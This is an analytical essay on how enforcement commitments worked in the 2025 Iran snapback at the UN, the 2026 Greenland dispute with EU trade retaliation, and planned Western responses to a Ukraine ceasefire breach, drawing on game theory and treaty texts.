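On 8 August the E3 (2025) told the UN that they would trigger the snapback unless Iran reached a diplomatic solution by the end of the month or accepted an extension of the deadline. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, interviewed in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*, gives the length of the proposed extension as six months. In a statement of 29 August, the E3 listed three conditions:

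- Iran would resume negotiations on a comprehensive agreement, which in practice meant talking to the United States.
- It would meet its obligations to the IAEA.
- It would take steps to address concerns about its highly enriched uranium.

The E3 had sent their notice the day before, and they kept the offer open for the thirty days that followed.

Iran's one substantial move came on 9 September, when its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections. Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, reports that the two men described the unpublished text differently. Grossi said it gave a clear understanding of the procedures, while Araghchi said the nature of the inspectors' access was still to be discussed. The Europeans thought the agreement insufficient because it set no dates for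 visits to the bombed sites.

South Korea, as the Council's president, submitted the draft to continue sanctions relief, and the Council voted on 19 September. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) lists Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan in favour. Nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft needed nine votes and received four, so it would have failed even without a veto.

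Russia and China then proposed a resolution that would have postponed the return of sanctions to 18 April 2026 and allowed further extensions, as summarised in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). On 26 September the same four members supported it and the same nine opposed it, according to UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

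The two sides disagree about why the talks failed. Araghchi said he and the French had made progress on a framework for an extension, but that France could not get American approval. The E3 said Iran had not engaged seriously. Both accounts could be true, because the first European condition depended on the United States as well as Iran.

The deadline passed at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, or midnight Greenwich time, as Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) had reported in advance. Sources therefore differ on whether the sanctions returned on the 27th or the 28th. The European notice left out one of the six resolutions, Resolution 1835 of 2008, but Resolution 2231 restores all six regardless of what the notice lists.

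The restored resolutions require Iran to stop enriching uranium and developing ballistic missiles. They also ban arms sales to Iran and freeze certain assets. The arms restrictions were not directly connected to the nuclear programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2025) describes them as part of a wider American-led effort to press Iran to comply. Davenport expected little economic effect, because American sanctions had already ended nearly all the business the deal allowed.

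### Was the notice valid?

The E3 argued that Resolution 2231 requires only a notice from a participating state that believes another has seriously failed to perform. Unlike the United States, they had never left the deal, and more than sixty IAEA reports documented Iran's breaches. The E3 had also begun the deal's dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, and the EU official who coordinated the deal had confirmed this the same day.

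Russia prepared its reply before the notice arrived. In *Letter dated 11 August 2025*, which has a legal paper attached, the Russian diplomat Polyanskiy (2025) argues that a state must complete the dispute procedure before it can go to the Council. He says the procedure never properly began, because paragraph 36 does not specify when the time limits start or which days count, and the parties never agreed on rules to fill these gaps. This argument goes too far, because Iran was one of the parties whose consent he thought necessary, so it could have blocked every complaint against itself by refusing to agree on the rules.

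Sedehi's legal analysis, *UN Sanctions on Iran*, makes a narrower version of the objection that is harder to dismiss. Sedehi argues that the Joint Commission never convened on the 2020 complaint and that the later steps never took place. The European notice records a commission meeting on 26 February 2020 as a follow-up to the complaint, and a ministerial meeting that December. The dispute is therefore about whether those meetings counted as steps in the procedure. Iran's argument about the three-member board is weaker, because the deal lets a party request a board but does not require one.

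Sedehi also finds the Europeans inconsistent, because they had rejected Iran's 2019 reductions on the ground that Iran had not exhausted the same procedure. In a letter to the EU, which the IAEA circulated as *INFCIRC/1311* (2025), Iran accused the EU of distorting this procedural history. The E3 say that Iran properly started the procedure only in July 2020, more than a year after its first breaches. Each side thinks that only its own complaint provided grounds for a lawful response.

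The other main objection concerns the Europeans' own conduct. They were due to lift further sanctions on 18 October 2023 but kept them in place. Russia, China and Iran argue that a state that breaks an agreement loses its rights under it, and cite an International Court of Justice opinion on Namibia. Sedehi notes that when asked to reject a claim at the preliminary stage because the claimant lacked clean hands, the court has repeatedly refused. He thinks good faith and reciprocity would be a better basis for the argument. The E3 say they upheld their commitments throughout. That is true only if keeping the sanctions in 2023 was a lawful response to Iran's breaches, and Iran uses the same kind of argument to defend reducing its own compliance.

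The Europeans' reading fits the text better. The resolution requires little of the notice, and the deal calls for a description of the complainant's good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure, which they gave at length. But no court has ruled on the question, and the Council's members decide for themselves what to recognise.

### Sanctions without a committee

The EU and Britain restored their own sanctions within days, and Japan and Turkey froze assets. UN staff updated the sanctions committee's website to show that the measures were back in force. Russia asked them to remove the update because the Council had not agreed on it. Russia and China treat the old resolutions as no longer in force and say that the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme ended on 18 October 2025.

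The snapback kept a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but Council members can still block their administration. Under the old resolutions, a committee of all fifteen members adds names to the sanctions lists and rules on exemptions, and a panel of experts investigates smuggling. The committee decides by consensus, so one member's objection can stop any decision, even the adoption of an agenda. The panel can continue only if the Council passes a resolution, and a permanent member can veto that.

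| Date | What the Council voted on | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continuing the relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Fails, so sanctions return |
| 26 September 2025 | Delaying the return | 4 | 9 | 2 | Fails |
| March 2026 | Holding a meeting on Iran | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passes |
| 10 September 2026 | Putting Iran on the agenda | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passes |
| 17 September 2026 | Extending the expert panel | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russia and China veto it |

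The votes in March and on 10 September 2026 were procedural, so no country could veto them. At the March meeting, the American representative complained that Russia and China were blocking the committee's work, according to UN Press' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Pakistan's delegate said the dispute was also keeping the Council from agreeing on who would chair its other committees.

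By September the committee still had no chair. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026), Russia and China had also rejected eight candidates for the expert panel. Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that the meeting on 10 September was about reviving the committee. A week later Russia and China vetoed the panel's renewal. Britain insisted that the sanctions themselves still bind every UN member. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that one possible substitute is a monitoring team run by willing governments, like the one that replaced the UN panel on North Korea.

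The return of sanctions gives governments that already wanted to restrict trade with Iran a firmer legal basis for doing so. But governments that want to trade with Iran can cite two permanent members of the Security Council that say the sanctions do not exist, and no UN body is able to investigate that trade. The effect is smaller than the negotiators of 2015 presumably had in mind.

Polyanskiy points out that Resolution 2231 also has no procedure for lifting sanctions again once the snapback has restored them. The Council would have to adopt a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Iran could accept every European demand and still depend on Washington for relief, which gives it less reason to accept them.

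### Inspections and war after the return

Iranian officials had threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if the sanctions returned, but on 26 September 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would stay in. Iran instead suspended the Cairo arrangement. The suspension is the clearest consequence of the snapback, because Iran announced it as a response. The wider loss of inspections started earlier, after the attacks in June.

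On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a new war with Iran, and their first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nothing in the record shows that the snapback put the United States and Iran back on the path to conflict, a risk Davenport had warned of in 2025. The first war preceded the snapback, and Washington had separately demanded that Iran dismantle all its enrichment. China's representative told the Council in March that nuclear talks were still under way when the United States and Israel attacked. If so, the return of UN sanctions had not ended diplomacy, although it may have hardened positions on both sides.

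The strikes of 2026 hit nuclear facilities again. On 9 September, for the first time in twenty years, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant later that month, but they have not seen any of the bombed sites since June 2025. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency said in a report of 13 November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material.

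The biggest gap concerns Iran's last known stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which was 440.9 kilograms. The agency estimates that this would be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Davenport thought that Iran had probably moved it to tunnels at Isfahan before the 2025 strikes. The agency has also never inspected a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and does not know exactly where it is, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

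Iran says that inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens further attacks. On 15 November its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused access to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). Three days later Grossi told reporters that he could not confirm that the programme was peaceful (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). In October he had told the Council that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. By then Trump was calling the war "effectively over" militarily, and his government was relying on economic pressure.

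### When both sides have promised to respond

The documents that set out the snapback also state how Iran would respond to renewed sanctions. The deal records Iran's warning that it would stop performing its commitments if the United States reimposed its sanctions or if UN sanctions returned, and Resolution 2231 repeats the warning about UN sanctions. The parties therefore agreed in 2015 to a text in which each side's response could trigger the other's.

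Schelling described the danger in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A negotiator gains by committing first to a position, because the other side must then give way or get nothing. If both sides commit to incompatible positions, neither can retreat. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, extended this argument in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019). He was worried about future AI systems, but his argument covers any parties that choose actions by their consequences. Such a party gives in to a credible threat if it learns of the threat in time, so each wants to commit before the other does. In their hurry, they may commit before they understand what they are committing to.

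The table shows a simple version, with the row party's payoff first.

| | Partner stays flexible | Partner commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Party stays flexible** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Party commits** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

A party that sees its partner commit does best to stay flexible and get 2. If neither can see what the other has done, the better choice depends on p, the chance that the partner has committed. Committing is worth 4(1 − p) and staying flexible is worth 3 − p, so committing is better when p is below one third. Suppose each side puts the chance at 30%. Each expects 2.8 from committing and 2.7 from staying flexible, so both commit and both get 0.

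The 2015 deal fits this pattern poorly, because the parties did not race. They negotiated both threats together and published them on the same day. The trouble came from the triggers, since each side reserved the right to judge the other's breach and could describe its own breach as a response. Iran called its reduced compliance a remedy for the American exit. When the Europeans began the dispute procedure in 2020, Iran called that a "remedy against remedy". The Europeans had opposed the American exit, but the deal's text gave both them and Iran grounds to dismantle an agreement they wanted to keep.

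The Iranian law of December 2020 looks more like Kokotajlo's race. Parliament passed it between Joe Biden's election and his inauguration, and its deadline for inspections fell about a month after he took office. A partner that was free to give way might have hurried to lift the sanctions, but Biden said Iran had to return to compliance first. Iran carried out the law, the sanctions stayed, and both sides were worse off than if either had given way.

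Iran also followed through on some threats more than others. It carried out the threat its parliament had made law, close to schedule and against the government's wishes. It carried out the written warning in the deal gradually, as the words "in whole or in part" allowed. It did not carry out the threat to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which officials had made in public but no law required. This is roughly the order commitment theory predicts, but leaving the treaty would also have been the most dangerous step for Iran, which alone might explain why it stayed.

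Removing the snapback would not have solved the problem, because Iran's first reductions in compliance were a response to American sanctions. The deal needed a binding judgement on whether one side's response was lawful before the other side responded in turn, but its three-member board could give only a non-binding opinion. The deal also left the Europeans without a prepared response if Washington defected. In 2019 they improvised a trade channel called INSTEX to help companies do business with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

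## Greenland and Europe's prepared trade retaliation, 2025–2026

Europe was better prepared for the dispute over Greenland than it had been for the American exit from the Iran deal. When President Donald Trump threatened in January 2026 to take Greenland, and then to put tariffs on countries that objected, EU law already contained two ways to retaliate against trade pressure. The EU had drafted both for other disputes and did not end up using either over Greenland.

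Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark with about 57,000 people. Denmark and the United States are NATO allies, and a 1951 defence agreement already let American forces operate on the island. The United States had about 10,000 personnel there at the height of the Cold War and about 150 by 2026. Seizing Greenland would have broken the North Atlantic Treaty, which established NATO. The threatened tariffs would have broken a July 2025 trade settlement in which the United States promised to cap its duties on many European goods at 15%.

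### An ally with unclear intentions

American officials contradicted each other about Greenland in the first weeks of 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was to buy it, while other officials called military action an option. Trump said he would act "whether they like it or not" and that he might have to choose between the island and NATO. He refused to rule out force, according to WVIA's *U.S. and Denmark reach deal to build U.S. military presence in Greenland* (2026). He had apparently not asked for an invasion plan, but American troops had just captured Venezuela's president in Caracas, so Denmark could hardly assume he was bluffing.

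Denmark had already planned its response to an invasion. A standing order from 1952 requires Danish soldiers to fight back immediately, without waiting for orders, if anyone attacks Danish territory. In January 2026 the government confirmed that the order still applied and that its troops in Greenland would shoot. The troops were therefore to open fire even if ministers in Copenhagen hesitated to fight the United States. The Danish broadcaster DR reported in March that soldiers had also brought blood supplies, as well as explosives to disable the runways at Nuuk and Kangerlussuaq. The explosives might have slowed a landing, but they could not have deterred one if Washington did not know about them.

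From 14 January, Denmark sent reinforcements, and small groups of soldiers from other European countries began to join them. The official purpose was an exercise against possible Russian activity. Outside analysts, and later Danish and foreign officials, described the force as a tripwire. It was too small to win, but it was placed so that an attacker would have to kill soldiers from several countries. Schelling had explained the American garrison in West Berlin in the same way.

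The official purpose of improving Arctic defence, which Trump had been demanding, let Europe prepare against the United States without calling it an enemy. But a tripwire force deters only if the potential attacker understands its purpose. Trump wrote that the Europeans had come to Greenland "for purposes unknown", and he announced tariffs in response. Germany's reconnaissance team went home the next day, and the German military said it had completed its mission "as planned".

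| Date in 2026 | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 January | | Danish reinforcements and the first allied soldiers head for Greenland |
| 17 January | Trump threatens eight countries with a 10% tariff, rising to 25% in June, until Denmark sells Greenland | |
| 18 January | | EU ambassadors hold an emergency meeting |
| 19–20 January | Trump again refuses to rule out force and says there is "no going back" | More Danish soldiers arrive, with the head of the army |
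| 21 January | Trump rules out force, then drops the tariffs | The European Parliament suspends approval of the trade deal |
| 23 January | | The European Commission says it will keep its own tariffs suspended |
| 1 February | The 10% tariff would have begun | |
| 7 February | | The EU's tariffs would have begun |

### What the North Atlantic Treaty provides

The treaty's authors were thinking about attacks from outside, and the text deals with a threat from a member only in general terms.

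Article 1 of the North Atlantic Treaty obliges members to settle disputes peacefully and to refrain from any threat or use of force inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations, so the US threat to take Greenland was arguably a breach even without military action. The treaty provides no court to rule on whether a member has breached it and sets no penalty for doing so.

Under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, members consult whenever one of them thinks a member's territory, independence or security is under threat, including from another member. The consultations need not lead to action.

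Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Article 6 extends this to islands in the North Atlantic, so it covers Greenland. The treaty makes no exception for an attack by a member. In practice NATO's council decides by consensus of all members, including the United States, so Washington could block any joint response to its own invasion. But each ally has a separate duty to help and could act without the council. Each owes only "such action as it deems necessary", which gives it about as much discretion as Britain had in 1936.

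Article 8 of the North Atlantic Treaty gives Greenland little extra protection. Members promise not to enter into any international engagement that conflicts with the treaty, but a seizure is not an engagement. A forced treaty of sale might be one, though the Vienna Convention already voids any treaty obtained by an unlawful threat of force.

A member can leave the North Atlantic Treaty under Article 13 by giving a year's notice to the government of the United States. The treaty has no procedure for expelling a member. Under the Vienna Convention, the other members could suspend the treaty towards a state that had seriously breached it, but only if they all agreed.

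Mette Frederiksen, Denmark's prime minister, described a harsher consequence in January when she said that an American attack on a NATO country would end NATO. Denmark would lose more from this than the United States, so her statement would fail Selten's test as a threat. It is better understood as what Schelling called a warning, a statement of what would happen whatever the speaker did. Allies who had seen the strongest member seize territory from one of the weakest would stop relying on the American promise to defend them.

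Smaller allies have occasionally used the alliance as leverage. When British warships and Icelandic patrol boats were ramming each other over fishing rights in 1976, Iceland threatened to close the base at Keflavik, which the Americans needed, and Britain conceded most of what Iceland wanted. Denmark's equivalent was the American base at Pituffik, in north-western Greenland, but closing it would have given Trump a new reason to say that the United States had to own the island.

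### Tariffs that would start by themselves

On 24 July 2025, the European Commission, which runs the EU's trade policy, adopted a package of extra duties on American goods ranging from maize and bourbon to cars and Boeing aircraft. The package was a response to the tariffs Trump had imposed earlier that year and his threats of much higher ones. According to the Commission's *EU extends suspension of EU rebalancing measures against the United States* (2026), it covered €93 billion of imports and also restricted €95 million of exports. *EU rebalancing measures on US origin goods published* (2025), a circular from the grain traders' association Gafta, lists rates of up to 30% and four starting dates between 7 August 2025 and 7 February 2026.

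Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reached their trade settlement three days after the Commission adopted the package. With the first duties days away, the Commission used an urgent procedure to suspend them. A regulation passed this way can last only six months, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1727* (2025). The suspension was therefore due to end on 6 February 2026, a date that nobody seems to have chosen as a warning to Washington.

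If the Commission had done nothing, the duties would have applied from the next day. All four starting dates would have arrived by then, so duties designed to be phased in over six months would have begun all at once. The EU would still have had to send the World Trade Organization (WTO) a formal notice, which it had postponed along with the duties.

This accident of timing helped Europe in January. Trump's tariffs were to begin on 1 February, and the EU's were to begin on 7 February unless they were suspended again. No European leader had to propose retaliation or find a majority for it. A government that feared a trade war would have had to persuade the Commission to propose another suspension while American tariffs were hitting six EU members. KELO-FM, an American radio station, later reported that the EU had "appeared poised" to let the package take effect.

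The retaliation package was aimed at American tariffs of 2025 and had no legal connection with Greenland. But many of those tariffs were still in force, and the EU had never accepted that they were lawful, so it could have let its own duties begin without proving anything about Trump's motives.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's other option was the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which the Commission proposed in December 2021, when China was blocking trade with Lithuania because of its dealings with Taiwan, and which the EU adopted in 2023. The European Parliament's *Economic coercion by third countries* summarises the instrument's definition of coercion as a foreign country applying or threatening measures that affect trade or investment in order to push the EU or one of its members into a particular choice. A tariff that would last until Denmark sold Greenland fits this definition very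 well.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) then requires several steps.

1. The Commission examines the foreign measure, normally for no more than four months.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, where the member governments sit, to confirm this. The Council has eight weeks, or ten in exceptional cases.
3. The EU tries to end the coercion through talks, mediation or a court.
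4. If this fails within a reasonable time, the Commission can adopt countermeasures. It should normally decide within six months of the Council's finding whether they are justified.

The Council decides by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No single government can block the finding, but four that together represent more than 35% of the population can. A committee of member governments then votes on the countermeasures and can reject them by qualified majority.

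The EU's countermeasures can go well beyond tariffs to shutting companies out of public contracts, limiting investment, restricting trade in services and suspending protection for intellectual property. These powers explain the nickname "trade bazooka", since the United States sells Europe far more services than it buys and so is vulnerable to restrictions on that trade.

The stages add up to about a year if each takes its normal maximum. Governments could move much faster, but they could not have finished in the two weeks between Trump's announcement and his first tariff. According to a recital reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, the instrument is meant mainly to deter, with countermeasures as a last resort. Its slowness weakens the deterrent, because a foreign government knows it will have months to settle before any countermeasures take effect. In January President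 Emmanuel Macron of France and some other leaders called for using the instrument, but the Council never voted on a finding.

### When retaliation must match the harm

WTO rules also give governments a right to retaliate. A member that wins a case against an illegal tariff can ask to suspend its own obligations to the loser if the loser does not comply. The WTO grants the request unless every member objects, including the one that made it, so the loser cannot veto it. The Iran snapback similarly required a vote to block the penalty rather than to impose it. The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm, and the loser can ask arbitrators to check the amount.

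Exporting countries can retaliate faster against safeguards, which are temporary barriers that protect an industry from imports. A country that cannot reach a satisfactory solution may withdraw "substantially equivalent" benefits without first winning a case. An earlier EU regulation, reproduced by the Czech industry confederation SPCR, invokes this rule. The EU classified Trump's 2025 tariffs as safeguards and relied on the same rule. The United States has long maintained that its metal tariffs are security measures, to which the rule doesn't apply.

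| | Suspended tariffs, January 2026 | Anti-Coercion Instrument | Retaliation after a WTO case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The suspension expires | The Council finds coercion, which may be only a threat | The loser of a case does not comply |
| **Who must agree** | Nobody | A qualified majority of governments, then the Commission | WTO panels and, if the amount is in dispute, arbitrators |
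| **Delay** | Three weeks from Trump's announcement | Up to about a year | Usually years |
| **If nobody acts** | The duties begin | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| **Limit on size** | The list adopted in 2025 | Commensurate with the injury, taking account of its gravity | Equivalent to the harm |

WTO retaliation has occasionally worked well against the United States. President George W. Bush put tariffs on steel in March 2002. The EU won its case against them in November 2003 and had duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods ready for mid-December. Bush lifted the tariffs on 4 December. By then American steelmakers had had about twenty months of protection, and nobody had to pay compensation for it. The process has since become slower because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. A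 country that loses a case can therefore stall by appealing.

Equivalence keeps a dispute over steel from growing into a much wider one. But it is a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, and it works poorly against coercion, because the coercer wants something worth much more to it than the trade at stake.

Suppose a government imposes tariffs to win something it values at 10, and thinks it has a 40% chance of success. The tariffs cost its own economy 1, so the attempt is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1, or 3. If the target retaliates in proportion to the harm it suffers, that costs the government another 2, and the attempt is still worth 1. Retaliation of that size deters the government only if it also convinces it that the target is less likely to give in. If the chance of success falls to 25%, the attempt is worth 2.5 − 3, or −0.5, and a rational government drops it. The €93 billion package probably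 mattered more as evidence that Europe would hold out over Greenland than as a burden on the American economy.

Europe also had unusually strong reasons not to retaliate. Its governments relied on the United States for their defence and for much of the intelligence Ukraine was using against Russia, and Trump could have withdrawn either. Duties on American goods would have raised prices for European buyers.

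### Why Trump changed course

On 21 January Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would not use force. Later that day he met Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, announced the "framework of a future deal" and withdrew the tariffs. Observers have offered four main explanations for why he withdrew them.

The timing is consistent with the threat of European retaliation having worked, since the package was about to take effect and the European Parliament had just suspended approval of the trade deal. R. Nicholas Burns, a former American ambassador to NATO, thought that Trump had met military, economic and political resistance he had not expected. The Commission's spokesman, Olof Gill, said only that "we achieved our objective through diplomatic and political means", as Ramsay reported in *EU to suspend planned counter-tariffs on $109 billion of U.S. goods*. But a spokesman trying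 to ease tensions would say this even if the threat of retaliation had worked.

American share prices fell by about 2% on 20 January, the first trading day after the tariff announcement. In his Davos speech, Trump blamed the fall on the dispute over Greenland, which he mistakenly called Iceland. His remark is the best direct evidence that he felt any particular pressure. It is consistent with the first explanation, because investors were worried about European retaliation as well as American tariffs.

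Trump faced broad opposition at home. A YouGov poll found that 8% of Americans supported an invasion and 73% opposed one. Leading Republicans in Congress objected, and Reuters reported that Trump's own aides had pressed him to drop the idea of using force. The legal basis for his tariffs was also weak. The Supreme Court was considering whether an emergency-powers law allowed him to impose them, and in February ruled that it did not.

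The meeting with Rutte gave Trump a framework to announce, but no document existed yet, and Rutte said that he and Trump had not discussed who should control Greenland. The framework may only have let Trump back down without embarrassment, in which case it does not explain why he wanted to.

Actual European retaliation did not cause Trump's reversal, because none had taken place. The terms of the later agreement did not cause it either, because negotiators had not yet written them. Trump gave up two separate threats, and different pressures may explain each. His aides' objections are relevant mainly to the threat of force, while the markets and the EU's package are relevant mainly to the threat of tariffs. The evidence can't separate the influence of the markets from that of the package, since both became important within the same four days. If Trump never meant to invade, the tripwire and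 the Danish standing order deterred nothing, though they may still have been sensible precautions.

The EU's later conduct is a reason for caution about the first explanation. After tariffs were struck down in February, Trump replaced them with temporary ones, which ran out in July. On 22 July, Euronews' *EU set to bow to fresh US tariffs after current regime lapses* (2026) reported that Europe was likely to accept new tariffs. The EU had repeatedly chosen to settle over ordinary tariffs, so if its threat of retaliation was credible in January, this was probably because the demand concerned territory.

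### The dispute by December 2026

The Commission renewed the suspension of its tariffs in February, this time with an end date it chose itself, 6 August. At the end of July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1893* (2026) replaced this with a suspension that has no end date. The Commission says it can reactivate the duties at any time, but they now stay suspended unless it acts. Governments that want to retaliate therefore have to win the argument, whereas in January the governments that wanted to avoid retaliation would have had to win it.

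After months of quiet negotiation, the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement on 22 September. It amends and supplements the 1951 agreement, according to its official title in the White House's *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2026). According to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh's *Đan Mạch thông qua thỏa thuận an ninh với Mỹ và Greenland*, the United States may set up defence areas at Narsarsuaq, in the south, and Mestersvig, in the east, and only NATO members may have bases in Greenland. The agreement recognises Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination, and it would stay in force if Greenland became independent.

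It is hard to say whether the threats got Trump any of this. When he announced the deal, the Associated Press could not tell how it differed from the 1951 arrangement (CityNews, *Denmark's leaders are cautiously optimistic about Trump's announcement of a Greenland deal*, 2026). Greenland's leaders had said before the crisis that they were open to closer cooperation on defence and mining. Permanent rights and a say over foreign investors go further than that general openness, so the pressure may have achieved something, although much less than ownership of the island.

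Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to 0, with 7 abstentions. Denmark's approved it unanimously on 19 November. It takes effect once Denmark formally tells Washington that the procedures are complete, according to the Reuters report in Chronicle.lu's *Denmark Ratifies Trump Deal Over Greenland, Hoping to End Conflict* (2026). The US Senate does not have to approve the agreement. Work then starts on a law to screen investors and on plans for the two new bases.

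Trump says the agreement gives the United States "permanent control over security, and all other needs, in Greenland", while Denmark says the agreement respects the kingdom's red lines. Officials have described no penalty if an American president renews the demand for the island. Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen, a political scientist in Copenhagen, told Reuters that the deal was more likely a beginning than an end.

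## The response plan for a ceasefire in Ukraine

Like the Greenland deal, the security memorandum that Ukraine signed with Russia and two Western powers in 1994 included no penalty for breaking it. Russia broke it twenty years later by seizing Crimea. In late 2025, nearly four years into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian, European and American officials tried to agree on a plan for who would respond, and how soon, if Russia broke a future ceasefire. By December 2026 there was still no ceasefire.

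### Consultation under the Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine inherited a large part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal when it became independent in 1991. It agreed to give the weapons up, and on 5 December 1994 signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (1994) with Russia, Britain and the United States. The other three promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, not to use or threaten force against it, not to coerce it economically and, with narrow exceptions, not to use nuclear weapons against it. They "reaffirmed" these promises because they had already made most of them, for instance in the UN Charter.

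Only two of the six points in the Budapest Memorandum cover what happens after a breach. The three powers would seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression, or a threat of it, "in which nuclear weapons are used". Russia could veto any such action. For every other breach, the four governments promised only that they "will consult".

The United States did not want to promise to fight Russia for Ukraine, so its negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances". The Russian and Ukrainian texts, which are equally authentic, use the word for "guarantees". Neither word obliged any signatory to defend Ukraine.

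When Russia moved into Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for consultations under the Budapest Memorandum. The American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris on 5 March, but the Russian minister did not join them. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations that October. The international lawyer Thomas Grant has used it to examine how to tell a legal instrument from a political one, but a ruling that it was a binding treaty would not have obliged anyone to defend Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelensky asked for consultations again in February 2022, five days before the full-scale invasion. Western governments then supplied substantial weapons and imposed substantial sanctions, but they chose these measures after the invasion, so the prospect of them could do little to prevent it.

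### The plan reported in February 2026

In February 2025 France and Britain began to assemble a coalition of the willing, countries that would help uphold a ceasefire and deter another Russian attack. More than thirty were taking part by 6 January 2026, when they met in Paris with Zelensky and two envoys of President Trump, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner. The Coalition of the Willing's *Paris Declaration* (2026) lists guarantees that would start once a ceasefire took effect, including American-led monitoring, a European-led multinational force and binding commitments to help Ukraine against a future attack. The leaders had yet to finalise those commitments, which "may include" military means, intelligence, diplomacy and sanctions.

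Four weeks later, on 3 February, the Financial Times reported a much more precise plan, citing three unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to the text in the Irish Times, *Ukraine agrees western military response for enforcing any ceasefire with Russia* (2026), officials had discussed the plan several times in December and January. *West agrees to respond militarily to Russia's ceasefire violations in Ukraine* (Fornusek, 2026) describes three stages.

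| When | Trigger | Reported response |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | A Russian violation | A diplomatic warning, and any action the Ukrainian army needs to take to stop the violation |
| After that | The fighting continues | Forces of the coalition of the willing step in |
| 72 hours after the first breach | The attack widens | A coordinated Western military response that includes American forces |

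The Financial Times said that Ukraine had agreed the plan with its partners, while European Pravda's *Media reveal details of allies' plan if Russia breaks ceasefire* (2026) described them as still discussing it. Reuters' *Ukraine agrees to multi-tiered ceasefire enforcement plan with Europe and US* (2026) said that the agency could not immediately verify the report.

The stages are also imprecise. Hromadske's *If Russia violates ceasefire, US ready to react 3 days later* took the first stage to mean that Ukraine would be on its own for a day. But the original wording, quoted in UNN's *Ukraine has agreed on a multi-level plan with Europe and the US*, promises a response "within 24 hours", which could come in the first hour. Fornusek describes the second stage as a deployment. But under the Paris Declaration the multinational force would go to Ukraine soon after the shooting stopped, so the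 second stage might instead mean allowing troops already there to fight. This would be much faster than sending them, but it would need rules of engagement, which RFE/RL's *Ukraine's Allies Pledge 'Robust' Security Guarantees After Russian War Ends* listed as unresolved in January.

### What became of it by December 2026

Governments have confirmed only the European part of the plan. In July the coalition announced that its multinational force was "ready to operate" on land, at sea and in the air, but only at Ukraine's request and after "a credible cessation of hostilities" (Prime Minister's Office, *Statement of the co-chairs of the Coalition of the Willing*, 2026). In November the force was holding an exercise called Koalicja-2026, mainly in Poland.

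The coalition's statements of July and November do not repeat the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, and some of the wording is weaker. In January the leaders wrote that the guarantees "will include" the listed components. On 19 November, after a meeting in Berlin, they wrote that the guarantees "could include" them (Bundesregierung, *Joint Statement*, 2026). The promise to help restore peace after another attack would be legally binding, but "subject to national procedures".

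The American role has changed most. The plan in Paris was for the United States to support the multinational force if Russia attacked it, and in early February Zelensky considered the talks with Washington on guarantees finished. In Berlin, Kushner said Trump was open to a guarantee modelled on NATO's Article 5. Zelensky asked what that meant and whether it involved American soldiers, according to the Romanian report *Ce înseamnă asta?* by Antena 3. On 21 November he told reporters he had not seen any such commitments in writing (Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky says Ukraine has yet to see written commitments*).

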